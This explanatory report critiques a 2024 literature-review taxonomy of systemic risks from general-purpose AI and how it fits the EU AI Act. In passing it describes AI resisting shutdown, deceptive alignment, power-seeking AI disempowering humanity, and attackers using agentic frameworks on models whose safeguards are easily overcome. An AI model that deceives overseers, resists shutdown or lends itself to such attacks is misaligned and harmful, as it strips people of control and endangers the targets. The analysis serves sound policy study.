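# The 2024 taxonomy of systemic risks from general-purpose AI by Risto Uuk and coauthors

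## What does "systemic risk" mean in EU law, and why was a taxonomy wanted?

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, by Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), is a literature review of how artificial intelligence might harm whole societies or economies. It draws on 86 academic documents to list 13 categories of risk and 50 sources of risk, which are things that cause a harm or contribute to it. The authors submitted the paper, dated 22 November 2024, to the preprint server arXiv two days later. They present it as a first version, with a more thorough one to follow.

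The lead author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, and at the Belgian university KU Leuven. None of the seven coauthors lists the institute as an affiliation. Lode Lauwaert is also at KU Leuven, Daniel Guppy is at the University of Otago, Carina Prunkl is at Utrecht University, Lucia Velasco is at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and Peter Slattery is at MIT FutureTech. Atoosa Kasirzadeh lists Google Research and the Alan Turing Institute, and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez is listed as independent. Uuk follows EU AI law closely and was still covering it for the institute two years after the taxonomy, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

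The paper takes the term "systemic risk" from the EU's AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by its research service, explains that the Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, and general-purpose AI models according to their capabilities. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many products, such as the language models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral. The Act classes the most capable of these as models with systemic risk. Their providers must notify the European Commission, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 and became enforceable a year later, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported.

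### The definition, piece by piece

The EU AI Act defines "risk" as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Under Article 3(65), a risk is "systemic" if it is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale across the value chain.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models can do, so the threshold rises as models improve. On a literal reading, a risk stops being systemic once the capability behind it falls below that threshold, even if the harm is as bad as before. The risk must also be "specific to" these capabilities. If an employer's CV-screening tool discriminates against women and a much simpler program would do the same, the harm is real and may be widespread, but it is hard to call it specific to the capabilities of the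 most advanced models.

Under the market condition, a significant impact may come either from the models' reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety or security, on fundamental rights or on society as a whole. Read literally, the definition allows models with enough users to meet this condition without any harm. This is odd in a definition of risk, but less so in a law whose formal purpose includes the working of the EU's internal market.

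The value chain runs from the company that trains a model, through the "downstream" companies that build products on it, to the people who use those products. A flaw in the model can reappear in every one of those products, and a downstream company may be unable to fix it. This is a good reason to put duties on the model's provider.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from spring 2025, paraphrases the legal definition more loosely. It describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at the time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. Less advanced models may qualify through their reach, scalability or scaffolding (the software that developers put around a model to extend what it can do). This is not easy to reconcile with a risk "specific to" the highest capabilities, but the rules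 for classifying models leave room for it.

### The 10^25 threshold

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model falls into the systemic-risk class if technical tests and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also place a model in the class if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The number of users is one of the criteria.

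In practice, the most important test is how much computation went into training a model. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, and 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros. The European Commission put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros, citing an estimate from the research group Epoch AI. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model exceeding the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page gives a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, or a hundredth as many, for a language-generating model to count as general-purpose at all.

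Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The Act requires the Commission to change the figure when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, and the Commission says the figure is under review. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets it at 10^25.

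Training compute measures how much computation went into a model, so a compute threshold cannot identify what might go wrong, wherever it is set. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold knows it has duties concerning systemic risks but still has to find out which risks those are.

### The examples in Recital 110

The Act explains systemic risk most fully in a recital, one of the numbered explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles. The text, as given in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models*, lists harms together with factors that make them more likely.

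The harms include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, damage to democratic processes and to public or economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The recital also lists concerns that it attributes to "international approaches", including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, interference with critical infrastructure, harmful bias, disinformation and loss of privacy. The last item is a chain reaction in which one event affects up to a whole city, field of activity or community.

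The contributing factors include a model's capabilities and reach, misuse, and the model's reliability, fairness, security, autonomy and access to tools. New or combined modalities, such as text with images, also contribute, as do the way the provider releases the model and whether someone can remove its guardrails. Other factors are poor alignment with human intent, control over physical systems, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

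Uuk and colleagues sort the recital in much this way and arrive at 14 risks and 16 sources. Sorting it requires some interpretation, because its drafters did not keep causes and harms apart. Self-replication appears in the recital as a risk, but Uuk and colleagues move it to the sources, which seems right, since a model can copy itself without hurting anyone. They also turn the recital's "offensive cyber capabilities" into an event, "cyber attacks", in their list of risks.

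### Why the law called for a list

Article 55 of the Act obliges providers in the top tier to assess and mitigate systemic risks "including their sources". The definition of systemic risk sets conditions but names no risks, and the recital's examples are explicitly open-ended, so two providers could read both in good faith and assess quite different risks.

Lawmakers left the detail to codes of practice, voluntary documents that explain how providers can meet their duties. Under Article 56(2)(c), reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, the AI Office (the Commission's unit for AI) and a board of member states' representatives are required only to "aim to ensure" that these codes identify the type and nature of systemic risks at Union level, with their sources where appropriate. This binding article does not mention a taxonomy. The term comes from the accompanying explanatory recital, under which codes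 should help to establish a "risk taxonomy" of systemic risks and their sources, according to the European Commission's *Recital 116* page.

The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the codes, a little over five months after the date on the paper. Uuk and colleagues cite both the deadline and the planned taxonomy, and offer their research as a contribution. Neither provision calls for an academic literature review, but the authors saw a task the drafters of the Code of Practice would face and supplied material for it. The drafters had less freedom than the authors. The European Commission ruled out using the Code to define the Act's key concepts, so any list in it had to fit the existing legal definition.

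The 2026 revision of the Act kept all these provisions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It changes the definition of a "safety component" in Article 3 and adds two definitions of company sizes there, but it does not change the definition of systemic risk. Article 51 and Article 56(2) are also unchanged. The one relevant change is in Article 56(6), which used to let the Commission approve a code by a formal legal act that gave it general validity across the Union. The Commission now instead assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result, and providers can rely on a code that passes. The reason given in the new regulation is that codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption that a provider complies with the law.

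### Three meanings of one term

The term "systemic risk" was established in finance before the AI Act. Uuk and colleagues note that in finance it typically means the potential collapse of an entire financial system through interconnected failures. The risk is systemic because institutions are connected, so when one bank fails, its creditors lose money and some of them can fail too.

The Act's definition requires no such connection. If an advanced model helped a small group make a biological weapon, the risk could qualify as systemic even if no failure spread from one institution to the next. The chain reaction at the end of Recital 110 is the closest the Act comes to the financial sense, and it is one example among many. Spread across the value chain differs from financial contagion because the risk passes downstream from a model to the products that depend on it, rather than between institutions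 that depend on each other.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term differently, for risks that arise from the widespread deployment of AI across society. It covers malicious use and malfunctions separately. The report therefore classes help with biological weapons as malicious use, although it is one of the Commission's standard examples of a systemic risk. Large-scale effects on employment fit the report's definition, but under the Act they would first have to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

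Uuk and colleagues quote Article 3(65) in full and write that they adopt its definition throughout. In the same sentence, they gloss systemic risk as "large-scale societal risks", and the paper uses this gloss in practice. It keeps the Act's concern with scale and society but drops the link to high-impact capabilities, the impact on the Union market and the spread across the value chain. The paper also looks beyond general-purpose models, since its research question covers "AI generally" as well. For example, a market crash caused by a narrow trading algorithm is a large-scale societal risk but not a systemic risk under the Act, because the algorithm is not a general-purpose model.

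The broader reading is defensible on practical grounds. The Act dates from June 2024, and the authors were already testing their searches in May. Hardly any of the research they could find would have used the legal definition, so a review that insisted on all its conditions might have had almost nothing to review. But the authors also count alignment with the Act's definition among the strengths of their study, and that claim is too strong for providers "working within the law's context". The paper does not check its risks against the conditions in Article 3(65), so someone still has to do that before a provider can conclude that the Act obliges it to assess a listed risk.

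The paper's conclusion moves further from the Act by describing systemic risks as usually cumulative and more like climate change than sudden events. That description fits the Safety Report's sense of the term but fits the Act's much less well, since the first example in Recital 110 is major accidents.

### The gap the authors claimed to fill

Uuk and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no one had yet attempted a systematic taxonomy of systemic risks from general-purpose AI. They describe the 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside as narrower. They also note that Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's taxonomy of the same year sorts societal-scale harms by who is accountable for them rather than by type of risk. The nearest precedent is probably Pegah Maham and Sabrina Küspert's 2023 map of unreliability, misuse and systemic risks from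 general-purpose AI. Uuk and colleagues used it when choosing their search terms but left it out of their survey of earlier taxonomies. Their claim to be first therefore depends on their taxonomy being systematic, which in turn depends on how they searched for and selected their documents.

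## How did the authors get from 1,781 documents to a taxonomy?

Uuk and colleagues wanted to know how academics characterise systemic risks from AI in general or from general-purpose AI in particular. They chose a systematic review, in which researchers fix their search and selection rules in advance so that others can check or repeat the work. They selected 86 documents this way. They then used a much less formal process to derive 13 categories and 50 sources of risk from those documents, and this step had the most influence on what the taxonomy contains.

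### The search

The authors accepted only academic documents in English, including journal articles, books, dissertations, conference papers, working papers and reports. They excluded blogs, newspapers, podcasts and speeches. Two of their three databases, Web of Science and Scopus, are large general indexes of scholarly work. They call the third MyHein, which is HeinOnline's personal tool for bookmarking documents and saving searches, according to its *Law Journal Library* page. They presumably searched HeinOnline itself, a legal database.

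Uuk and coauthors drew their search terms from the AI Act and from eight papers on large-scale harms from AI, then built two candidate search strings. Both required at least one of the terms "artificial intelligence", "artificial general intelligence" or "general purpose AI". The loose string also required a word such as "systemic" or "existential" and a word such as "risk" or "harm", not necessarily side by side. The phrase string instead required a fixed phrase, such as "systemic risk" or "societal impact". In May 2024, three reviewers tested both strings by judging the titles of the results, newest first.

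| Database | Loose string: relevant results | Phrase string: relevant results |
|---|---|---|
| Web of Science | 32 of 200 | 45 of 200 |
| Scopus | 22 of 200 | 47 of 200 |
| MyHein | 10 of 78 | 51 of 176 |
| Total | 64 of 478 (13.4%) | 143 of 576 (24.8%) |

The authors adopted the phrase string because it gave both a higher share and a higher number of relevant results. The higher number adds little evidence, because the reviewers apparently looked at only the newest 200 results for each string in Web of Science and Scopus, so the string with the higher share was bound to have the higher number too. The test also measures only how much irrelevant material a string brings in, not how much relevant material it misses, and requiring exact phrases usually means missing more.

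In MyHein, the loose string returned fewer than half as many results as the phrase string. It should have returned more, since nearly every document containing the phrase "systemic risk" also contains the two words separately. Perhaps the database handled the two strings differently. The phrase string also omits "extinction risk", which is on the authors' list of terms, and includes "existential harm" twice. This looks like a copying error, probably a fairly harmless one, since papers about human extinction tend to mention existential risk too.

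The eight papers that supplied the search terms offer a rough check on coverage. Only one, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha's 2021 article "Beyond the Individual", is among the final 86. It is also the only one listed in the references as a conventional journal article. The other seven are four arXiv preprints, two papers on the preprint repository SSRN, and a think-tank report. The eligibility rules allow working papers and reports, but Web of Science and Scopus mainly cover journals, books and conference proceedings.

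The overview of catastrophic risks by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside and the taxonomy by Critch and Russell both helped shape the search, but neither is in the literature that Uuk and his coauthors' taxonomy summarises. Much of the research on advanced AI first appears as preprints, so their absence is a serious gap. The authors list the small number of databases they searched as a limitation. They also acknowledge that they chose their keywords after a brief, unstructured reading of the literature and may have missed some.

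### From 1,781 documents to 86

The search found 1,781 documents, and removing duplicates left 1,452. Three researchers independently screened all the titles and abstracts in Rayyan, an online screening tool, and settled disagreements by discussion. They kept 112 documents.

That is under 8% of the total, against 24.8% in the May test. It is also fewer than the 143 results that the reviewers had marked as relevant in the test, which covered only part of the search results. Some of those 143 were probably duplicates from different databases, and an abstract can show that a promising title is off topic. Still, the drop is large and the authors do not explain it, though they say that screening involved subjective judgment and may have excluded useful papers.

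The authors rightly count the independent screening among the study's strengths, since having three people read every abstract guards against one person's blind spots. But they do not report how often the three agreed. Reviewers often report a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects the rate of agreement for chance. Without one, a reader cannot tell whether the selection rules were clear or whether the final list depended heavily on the discussions.

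After checking the 112 documents more thoroughly, the authors dropped 26. By a count of the reasons in their appendix, 16 did not discuss risks, four did not discuss large-scale risks and three were not focused on AI. The authors could not find the full text of two more and judged another not to be academic.

A few of these decisions look strange. The authors dropped "When Brain Computer Interfaces Pose an Existential Risk" for not discussing large-scale risks, although an existential risk is a large-scale risk. They dropped "Existential risk from AI and orthogonality" for not discussing risks at all. But they kept a 2018 paper on the dangers of finding an alien AI during the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Both exclusions may make sense to someone who has read the full texts, but the appendix gives each of them only a few words.

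### What the 86 documents are about

The 86 documents date from 2014 to 2024. By a count of the paper's list, 52 are from 2022 or earlier, 14 from 2023 and 20 from 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so about 60% of the documents predate wide public use of general-purpose models.

Only five titles mention large language models, ChatGPT, foundation models or generative AI, and none uses "general-purpose AI". Nineteen contain "existential", "catastrophic" or a close variant, and four contain "systemic risk". This is striking for a review of risks from general-purpose AI, although a title is an imperfect guide to a paper's content.

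The search string is partly responsible. It does not include "language model", "foundation model" or "generative AI", so the search could find a paper on one of these only if the paper also used one of the three broader terms. Most such papers probably do say "artificial intelligence" somewhere, so the missing terms may have mattered less than the choice of databases, but adding them would have been easy.

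Much of the literature the search found is about AI other than general-purpose AI. At least four titles are about finance, where trading algorithms are usually narrow systems. Other documents discuss artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that would match or exceed human ability in all areas, and some of these were published years before anyone had built a capable language model.

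Older arguments can still apply to general-purpose models. If a very capable system would resist shutdown because shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal, it hardly matters whether the person who made the argument had a language model in mind. But someone has to show that the argument carries over, and Uuk and coauthors do not mark which of their categories rest on research about general-purpose models. On this evidence, the paper is better described as a taxonomy of the large-scale AI risks that academics discussed between 2014 and 2024 than as a taxonomy of risks from general-purpose AI. The authors acknowledge in the executive summary that the literature may miss or underrepresent newer risks.

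The 86 documents are also less independent of each other than they might seem, because some share authors. Matthijs Maas wrote or co-wrote five of them, and Alexey Turchin and Jess Whittlestone each wrote or co-wrote three. The authors say that a significant portion of the documents did not go through peer review, which they accepted in order to include a broader range of views. Their list does not show which ones.

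### The rapid review

Uuk and coauthors say they chose thematic analysis, a way of reducing a large body of text to a manageable set of themes. They also describe coding, a related technique in which researchers break texts into passages, examine them and group them into categories. When done fully, coding leaves a record linking each category to the passages behind it.

For this version, Uuk and colleagues did what they call a rapid review of the 86 documents. They noted the risks and sources they found and organised them using the Act's definitions and examples. They list the rapid review as a limitation, since a fuller analysis might find more risks and sources or make the concepts clearer. They do not say how many people read each document or how they turned their notes into 13 categories. Another team could derive a rather different taxonomy from the same documents.

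Using the Act as a guide makes sense for a paper meant to help with the Act, but it makes the result less independent. If researchers sort the literature with the Act's examples in mind, we should expect some resemblance between their categories and those examples, so the resemblance is not academic confirmation that the lawmakers chose well. The taxonomy also departs from the Act's examples, since its categories for the environment and for harms to non-humans have no direct counterpart among those in Recital 110.

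The authors planned to refine the taxonomy with a method that Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann published in 2013 for information systems research. According to *An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2021), the designer first derives one overarching property, the "meta-characteristic", from the taxonomy's purpose and intended users. All later distinctions must relate to this property. For a taxonomy that helps companies assess risks, it might be the kind of harm a model could do to society.

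Next, the designer sets conditions in advance for when the taxonomy is finished. Some concern whether it is valid, for example whether its classes overlap, and others concern whether it is useful. The designer then works in rounds until the taxonomy meets all the conditions. In each round, the designer either groups real cases and looks for what they have in common, or proposes distinctions from theory and tries them on cases. Uuk and colleagues report no meta-characteristic, no conditions for finishing and no repeated rounds.

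Shortcuts of this kind are common. Kundisch and colleagues examined 164 articles on taxonomies in information systems and found that authors often give too little detail about how they built their taxonomies. Only 56 articles evaluated a taxonomy. Uuk and colleagues did state what they had left for later.

That later version does not seem to have appeared in the two years since, so anyone who uses the taxonomy today is using the first draft. An undated announcement for a later talk by Uuk, *Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, gives the same 86 papers, 13 categories and 50 sources, and still calls them "early findings". Uuk also coauthored *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, published March 2026), which presents a taxonomy of AI risks, but this is a separate project, and the 2024 paper cites an earlier version of it.

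### How far a reader can check the result

The authors count detailed documentation among the study's strengths. This is mostly fair for the search and selection, because they print both search strings, list every included document and give a reason for every document dropped at the last stage. But they do not give the date of the final search. They also mention "explicit coding approaches", although the coding was still under way, and refer to an appendix on a "random document selection process" that is not in the paper.

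The evidence for the taxonomy itself is much thinner. The appendix of quotations about types of risk covers only two of the 13 categories, Control and Democracy. Two of its quotations come from "Ethical Principles and Governance for AI", which is not in the list of 86 documents under that title.

The appendix on sources of risk has 38 quotations from nine documents. Fifteen come from Smuha's article and nine from a 2024 paper by Adam Bales and two coauthors. Uuk and his coauthors present these as selected quotations, so their notes may well contain more support. But they do not say how many documents support each category or source of risk. Readers therefore cannot tell from the tables whether a concern appears in half the literature or in a single paper. The tables also do not link the categories to the 50 sources of risk, so a company worried about one category cannot look up which sources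 contribute to it.

The missing counts matter more because the authors call their work "purely descriptive". They record what academics have written without judging whether a risk is plausible or how important it is relative to others. This is reasonable for a literature review, but it means that a risk's inclusion in the taxonomy shows only that the authors found it in the literature, not that it is likely or that many researchers take it seriously.

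Uuk and his coauthors list the risks alphabetically and without weights, but they suggest that policymakers can use the taxonomy to prioritise risks, which is hard to do with such a list. Their abstract also names knowledge gaps, challenges in recognising harm, and the unpredictable trajectory of AI development as three "key sources" of systemic risk, without explaining what makes them key. The first two are prominent in the quotations from Smuha's 2021 article, so their place in the abstract may owe more to that one paper than to the literature as a whole.

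## What are the 13 categories and 50 sources, and how well do they fit together?

### The 13 categories

Uuk and colleagues list the 13 categories alphabetically and do not rank them, because their relative importance may vary with context and over time. The last column of the table gives the closest example in Recital 110 of the AI Act. The paper does not make these matches.

| Category | What it covers | Closest example in Recital 110 |
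|---|---|---|
| Control | AI that acts against human interests because it is misaligned, rogue or out of control | Loss of control, poor alignment with human intent |
| Democracy | Weaker democratic processes and less trust in institutions | Damage to democratic processes |
| Discrimination | Bias and inequality that AI creates, prolongs or worsens on a large scale | Harmful bias and discrimination |
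| Economy | Upheaval in jobs, wealth inequality, financial instability, exploitation of workers | Damage to economic security |
| Environment | Pollution and effects on the climate | None |
| Fundamental rights | Large-scale violation or erosion of basic rights and freedoms | Loss of privacy, threats to human rights |
| Governance | Failures of regulation and oversight, because AI is complex and changes fast | None |
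| Harms to non-humans | Large-scale harm to animals, and the creation of AI that can suffer | None |
| Information | Large-scale influence on communication and on how people form beliefs | False content, disinformation |
| Irreversible change | Deep and possibly permanent damage to social structures, culture and relationships | None |
| Power | Concentration of military, economic or political power in whoever controls AI | None |
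| Security | Threats to national and international security, such as cyber warfare and arms races | Offensive cyber capabilities, damage to public security |
| Warfare | AI that amplifies the effects or failures of CBRN weapons | CBRN risks |

Each description in the paper is a single sentence. The appendix of quotations gives a better idea of what the authors had in mind for the two categories it covers. Under Control, they quote a four-step argument by the philosopher Leonard Dung. He argues that AI that could disempower humanity looks possible by 2100, and that competition makes it likely someone will build it. Because alignment is hard and many groups may build such AI, some of it will be misaligned. Disempowering humanity would help with many different goals, so misaligned AI will try to do it. According to another quoted passage, an AI that cannot carry out long-term plans poses little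 risk of this kind.

The same category includes much more ordinary failures. The legal scholar Matthew Scherer, also quoted in the appendix, distinguishes a local loss of control, in which the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, from a general loss, in which no human can. A corrupted file could cause a local loss. Both kinds of loss fit the description of Control, but only a general loss is plainly a risk to society as a whole.

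### The 50 sources

The table of sources is also alphabetical. Uuk and colleagues note that the sources are of many kinds, including data, model capabilities, business dynamics and the limits of governance, but they do not group them by kind. The six groups below are this report's own, and someone else could reasonably place a few sources differently.

| Group | Sources |
|---|---|
| Capabilities and their misuse (14) | Automating jobs; replacing humans in more roles; enhancing pathogens; persuading people; widespread persuasion tools; surveillance; financial trading; pattern recognition that feeds market bubbles; making personal decisions for people; high-speed operation; potential as a weapon; dual use; terrorist access; use by totalitarian regimes |
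| Model flaws (10) | Misaligned objectives; indifference to human values; deceptive alignment; power-seeking; "evolutionary dynamics"; lack of moral reasoning; biased or incomplete training data; false output; weakness against adversarial inputs; limited "generative accuracy" |
| Competition and markets (8) | Development races; geopolitical rivalry; winner-take-all dynamics; advertising; conflicting design objectives; the pursuit of AI that outthinks humans; exploited labour; energy use |
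| Dependence and interconnection (6) | Algorithmic monoculture; centralised platforms; dependence on particular providers; overreliance in critical sectors; automation bias; interconnected networks |
| Weak oversight (6) | Limited human oversight; high autonomy; regulation that lags behind; resistance to international law; combined regulatory, management and operational failures; unpredictable AI development |
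| Difficulty of seeing and attributing harm (6) | Trouble recognising harm; the knowledge gap; opaque networks; synthetic content that is hard to detect; responsibility divided among many actors; unclear causes when components interact |

Algorithmic monoculture means that many organisations rely on the same few models, so one flaw can affect all of them at once. Automation bias is people's tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it. A deceptively aligned model appears to share its developers' goals during development but may behave dangerously after release.

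The capabilities and flaws make up 24 of the 50 sources, and a provider can test or change many of these in its own model. Most of the other 26 lie in markets, institutions and people's habits, where one company can do much less. For example, a provider could report that winner-take-all dynamics contribute to a risk but have no obvious way to mitigate them.

### Why societal harm can go unchallenged

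Nathalie Smuha, who works at KU Leuven, as do Uuk and Lauwaert, has written about two of the sources that the abstract calls key, knowledge gaps and challenges in recognising harm. Her paper *Beyond the individual* (2021) distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm. If the police use a biased facial recognition system, a person of colour who is discriminated against as a result suffers an individual harm, and all such harms together are a collective harm. Societal harm is damage to an interest that everyone shares. In this case it is the interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, which includes people whose faces the system never scans.

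EU law relies heavily on the individuals affected by harmful AI to challenge it, and Smuha explains why they often won't. AI systems are opaque, and the organisations that use them may disclose little about how, so people may not notice a harm, and those who do can struggle to prove what caused it. Smuha calls this the "knowledge gap" problem. In the "threshold" problem, someone knows about the harm but considers it too small to justify the cost of a legal challenge. For example, a manipulative political advert might do each voter very little harm, even if millions of such adverts change the result of an election. Smuha also describes an "egocentrism" problem, in which people consent to a practice for personal gain although it also harms others.

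Societal harm also tends to appear late and build up through repetition. Many people often contribute to it, so nobody feels responsible. Smuha finds this "many hands" problem at three levels: the components of a system, the staff of the organisation using it, and the wider network of organisations that deploy it.

At least four of the 50 sources closely follow Smuha's account: the knowledge gap, the difficulty of recognising harm, and both entries on attribution. But the table attributes the knowledge gap to the complexity of AI, whereas Smuha also blames a lack of transparency about how organisations use AI, which a law could require them to correct. The table has no entry for the egocentrism problem.

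These problems mostly explain why a harm continues rather than why it starts. They still meet the paper's definition of a source, which includes contributing factors, but they need different remedies than a flaw in a model does. Smuha takes remedies from environmental law, including public impact assessments, independent monitoring, and a right to challenge certain public decisions without proof of personal harm. The gap may remain, since Lund argues in *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis for Sweden's National Board of Trade, that EU rules still miss the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems on society.

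Uuk and colleagues also conclude that systemic risks rarely have a single source and are usually cumulative rather than sudden. The first claim is hard to dispute, but almost any harm would have several sources when there are 50 to choose from. The claim about accumulation is more interesting but has less support, because it is about frequency and the paper contains no counts. The appendix quotes two articles on the accumulative character of AI practices, Smuha's and one by Renee Shelby and coauthors. The Shelby quotation repeats Smuha's phrase "widespread, repetitive or accumulative character" with a page reference, so both quotations probably originate with Smuha.

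Inequality, pollution and distrust tend to build up gradually, but the harm from the release of an engineered pathogen or a cyberattack that shut down a power grid would not. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, one of the coauthors, has written a paper whose title includes both "decisive" and "accumulative" existential risks from AI. Starting with both kinds seems better than treating one as typical.

### A worked example: AI-assisted cyberattacks

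In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) gives advice on defending against them. The attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI model plan and carry out an attack with little human help. Developers first built these tools for red teaming, in which security staff attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses.

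According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), attackers combine the frameworks with cheap open models or with model access bought from illegal resellers. The effects on victims range from outages to compromised systems. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in. Within 90 minutes, the agent found and exploited a flaw in how the organisation's software handled database commands. Loui said even older models such as DeepSeek are useful to attackers because their safeguards are easy to overcome.

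Artex, the framework now receiving the most attention, was reportedly behind an attack that compromised the European Commission in October (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC stressed that the attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The frameworks are fast, exhaustive and cheap to run, but they don't give attackers fundamentally new abilities.

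The natural category in the taxonomy is Security, whose description mentions cyber warfare. The fit is imperfect because the description is about national and international threats, and some of the attackers are ordinary criminals. If the attackers stole patient records, Fundamental rights would fit too.

Several sources apply: the frameworks are dual-use, the models can be used as weapons, the attacks are fast, and the models' safeguards fail against adversarial inputs. "Combination failures" could cover the victims' failure to fix known weaknesses.

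But the table of 50 omits some of the most important causes. It has no entry for how a provider releases a model, a model's access to tools, the removal of guardrails, or models that copy themselves or train other models. Uuk and colleagues took all of these sources from Recital 110, so a company that used only the table could overlook causes that the Act mentions. One likely reason for the omissions is that most of the 86 documents predate wide use of general-purpose models.

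It is harder to say whether the attacks meet the Act's legal definition. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reduces that definition to three tests: significance, a specific link to high-impact capabilities, and spread across the value chain. The attacks could well be significant, since they affect many sectors and reportedly reached the Commission. They fit the value chain test less closely, but attackers are in effect building products on top of a model, and all of them can exploit a weakness in its safeguards.

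The case for calling the risk specific to high-impact capabilities looks weak, because many attackers are using older models to exploit old weaknesses. But the resellers may be supplying access to leading models, in which case some of the attacks could involve high-impact capabilities. The frameworks also contribute to the danger. According to a passage of the Act quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components. The definition of systemic risk concerns the capabilities of models, so a lawyer would have to decide how much of the danger comes from the model and how much from the framework. The Commission's looser paraphrase, which allows scaffolding to count, would make it easier to conclude that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities.

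A different cyber risk passes the test more easily. In December the NCSC warned about the offensive abilities of frontier models in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). If a leading model can find or exploit weaknesses that lesser models cannot, the link to high-impact capabilities is straightforward. The taxonomy puts both cases under Security and suggests much the same sources for both, although the Act might require a provider to assess only one.

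### Overlaps and gaps in the categories

Security and Warfare overlap most clearly, since an arms race in AI-assisted nuclear weapons belongs in both. The description of Warfare mentions only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a war fought with autonomous drones would have to go under Security or perhaps Control. A terrorist's biological weapon, however, fits the description of Warfare even if there is no war.

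The Democracy and Power categories also overlap. A quotation under Democracy, from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that a few people controlling superhuman AI would have unprecedented power, in contradiction to the very principle of democracy. It would fit equally well under Power. Discrimination similarly overlaps with Fundamental rights, since freedom from discrimination is a fundamental right.

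Governance is both a category and a group of sources. The category's description begins with a cause, the complexity and rapid change of AI, and ends with failures of regulation and oversight. Two entries in the table of sources, on regulation that lags behind and on resistance to international law, describe nearly the same problems. The category may be worth keeping because a breakdown of public accountability can be a harm in itself, as Smuha argues about the rule of law when officials rely on AI they cannot assess. But the paper's description doesn't include that argument, and poor governance of a technology is usually worrying because of the harm the technology might then cause.

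The category Irreversible change is named after a property that almost any harm could have. A lost species, a dead patient and a permanent dictatorship are all irreversible, but they belong in different categories. The category's description is mostly about social structures, cultural norms and relationships, so "Social and cultural change" would have been a clearer name. Human extinction, which is also irreversible, appears in neither the table of categories nor the table of sources, although many of the 86 titles mention existential or catastrophic risk. It could fall under Control or Warfare, depending on its cause.

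Public health, critical infrastructure and major accidents have no category of their own, though the recital names all three. Suppose an electricity company gives an AI agent too much responsibility and a simple mistake cuts power to a city. The economic damage would fit under Economy, but the blackout itself has no obvious place, because nobody attacked anything and the agent need not have been misaligned or out of control. The table does list a cause of the accident, "Overreliance in critical sectors", among its sources.

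The 86 documents include one on "normal AI accidents", one on global health and one on biological threats to public health. Uuk and coauthors evidently had material relevant to this gap and either divided it among other categories or left it out.

Uuk and coauthors respond to overlaps by calling the categories "distinct but interconnected" and saying that the connections could make the risks more severe and more likely. In one example of a connection from the appendix, mass unemployment (a harm under Economy) could help populists win elections (a separate harm under Democracy). An overlap is different because the same harm fits two categories. Anyone who used the categories to count incidents would need a rule for such cases, or the totals would depend on who did the counting.

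### Repeats and odd labels among the sources

The number 50 also depends on how finely the authors divided the sources. "Ability to persuade" and "Widespread use of persuasion tools" are similar, though one could reasonably separate what a model can do from how many people use it. The entry on indifference to human values is described almost exactly as misalignment, which has its own entry. Two entries cover attribution, one involving many actors and the other many components, which Smuha treats as levels of a single problem. Automating jobs and replacing humans are also hard to tell apart. Merging these four pairs would leave 46 sources, and a stricter editor could merge more.

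Near-repeats like these are a known problem in the field. Slattery and colleagues observe that people use different words for the same AI risk and the same word for different risks. A quick review that collects concerns from 86 documents can easily copy their inconsistent wording.

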